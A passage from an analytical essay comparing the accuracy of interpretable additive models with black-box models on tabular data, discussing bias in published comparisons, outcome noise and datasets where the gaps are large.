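|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 145 | 0.00 | −0.18 to 0.18 |
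| High | 137 | 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.47 |

In the comparisons at high risk of bias, the other models had an advantage over logistic regression of 0.34 on this scale, or an AUROC of about 0.85 if logistic regression has 0.80. The remaining comparisons showed no advantage. Kapoor and Narayanan found the same pattern in civil-war prediction, where the apparent advantage of complex models came from leakage.

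The result for the careful comparisons is less exact than "no performance benefit" suggests. At an AUROC of 0.80, the interval from −0.18 to 0.18 runs from about 0.77 to 0.83, which is compatible with an average gain of two points. The gaps in the GAM papers are often smaller than that. The machine learning category also included single trees, which are interpretable and often inaccurate, so the average does not represent the best black box.

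Most of the studies were small, with medians of 1,250 patients and eight outcome events per candidate predictor. Flexible models had little chance to learn complicated patterns from so few events. The review is still good evidence that biased comparisons exaggerate the benefit of black boxes, but it is weaker evidence about the accuracy gap at a hospital with records of 100,000 patients. It also predates tabular foundation models.

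### Noisy outcomes or small tables

The small gaps have two main explanations. One is that the outcomes are noisy, so many different models, including some simple ones, predict them about equally well. The other is that the public tables have too few cases, or too few details about each case, for flexible models to predict better than simple ones. A hospital loses little accuracy by choosing a GAM if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, a hospital with more data could underestimate the gap by relying on these benchmarks.

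A short calculation shows how noise narrows a gap. Suppose a model is wrong about a share e of cases, and chance then flips a share p of the outcomes. The model's measured error becomes

$$e' = p + (1 - 2p)\,e$$

Two models with error rates of 5% and 10% are five percentage points apart. If random noise flips 20% of the outcomes, their error rates become 23% and 26%, and the gap shrinks to three points. If it flips 40%, the error rates are 41% and 42%. The first model still fits the underlying pattern much better than the second, but their scores are almost the same. The first model's advantage also matters less in practice, because so many of the outcomes are random.

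Lesia Semenova, Cynthia Rudin and their co-authors argued in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts with Noise* (2023) that noisy outcomes make the validation scores of complex models less reliable, which leads analysts to choose simpler types of model. Within a simpler type, a larger share of all possible models performs nearly as well as the best one. In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022), Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr estimated this share on many public datasets. Where it was large, different algorithms tended to perform similarly. But algorithms could also perform similarly where the share was small, so similar scores do not prove that a dataset has many good models.

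The survey *Interpretable Machine Learning*, which Rudin co-authored, says a reader might find it "absolutely magical" that simple and accurate models exist for so many real datasets. The noise argument helps explain why they exist.

The contrast between regression and classification fits the argument. The regression datasets in TabArena include the strength of concrete, the noise of an aerofoil and the temperature at which materials become superconducting. These quantities depend closely on the measured features, so there is little noise to mask a model's errors, and the EBM falls furthest behind on these datasets. Many of the classification datasets concern people's decisions, such as whether a customer will leave a bank, which depend on many factors missing from the data. Billa and colleagues' results also fit, since their methods ranked consistently only on regression. The evidence is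 indirect, however. RMSE is also sensitive to differences that do not affect AUROC, and the inconsistent ranking on classification could be because many of the test sets were small.

Results from foundation models are evidence against the strongest version of the noise explanation, that boosted trees had already captured everything predictable in these tables. TabPFN-3 leads LightGBM by 240 points on the same 51 datasets, and LimiX-2 leads CatBoost by two points of AUROC on AIMultiple's medium-sized mixed tables. Trees and GAMs may sometimes have tied because both missed predictable patterns. However, leaked test rows could explain part of the lead for any model pretrained on real tables.

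The evidence is mixed on whether public tables have too little detail. XGBoost and logistic regression both scored higher with the richer features that Johnson and colleagues extracted from MIMIC than they did in the GAM papers, but the gap between them usually stayed small. Those features were still summaries, and a network trained on the full sequence of measurements might gain more. Rubachev and colleagues used industrial tables with many more columns, and XGBoost beat a linear model by five points on loan defaults, but they did not test a GAM.

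### Where large gaps appear

The clearest large accuracy losses occur on datasets where the effect of one feature depends strongly on several others. In the comparisons below, all the interpretable models are GA2Ms. The CoverType result comes from Radenovic and colleagues, and the other results come from Chang and colleagues.

| Dataset | Approximate rows | Measure of error | GA2M | Black box | Extra error of the GA2M |
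|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoverType | 581,000 | Share wrong | 10.9% | 3.1% (neural network) | 252% |
| Bikeshare | 17,000 | RMSE | 50.1 | 36.2 (NODE) | 38% |
| Higgs | 11 million | Share wrong | 25.7% | 21.0% (NODE) | 22% |
| Year | 515,000 | RMSE | 8.92 | 8.86 (XGBoost) | 1% |

The Higgs dataset contains simulated particle collisions, and the task is to separate those that produced a Higgs boson from the rest. The GA2M makes about 47 more mistakes than NODE in every 1,000 collisions. With millions of rows, chance can't explain a difference that large. Physicists calculate quantities such as the mass of a decaying particle by combining the energies and directions of several other particles. A GA2M can't fully reproduce these calculations because it only adds up functions of one or two features.

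The number of rows alone does not determine the size of the gap. Year has half a million songs, yet the GA2M's error is within 1% of XGBoost's, while the gap is large on Bikeshare, which has only about 17,000 rows. The gap can also be large on noisy data, since even NODE misclassifies about one in five Higgs collisions. The first three datasets all have a pattern that needs more than two features at a time. On CoverType, adding triplets nearly closes the gap. On Bikeshare, part of NODE's lead might come from splitting neighbouring hours randomly between the training and test sets.

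Small tables could hide gaps of this kind, because a model needs many examples to learn how four or five features act together. Researchers could test this on Higgs by training a GA2M, boosted trees and a neural network on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million collisions, and scoring them all on the same large test set. If the gap were negligible at 10,000 rows and grew from there, ties on tables the size of MIMIC-II would be weak evidence that the models would also tie on larger hospital databases. Researchers could then repeat the runs with 10% or 20% of the outcomes flipped in the training and test sets, to measure how much this noise narrows the gap at each size.
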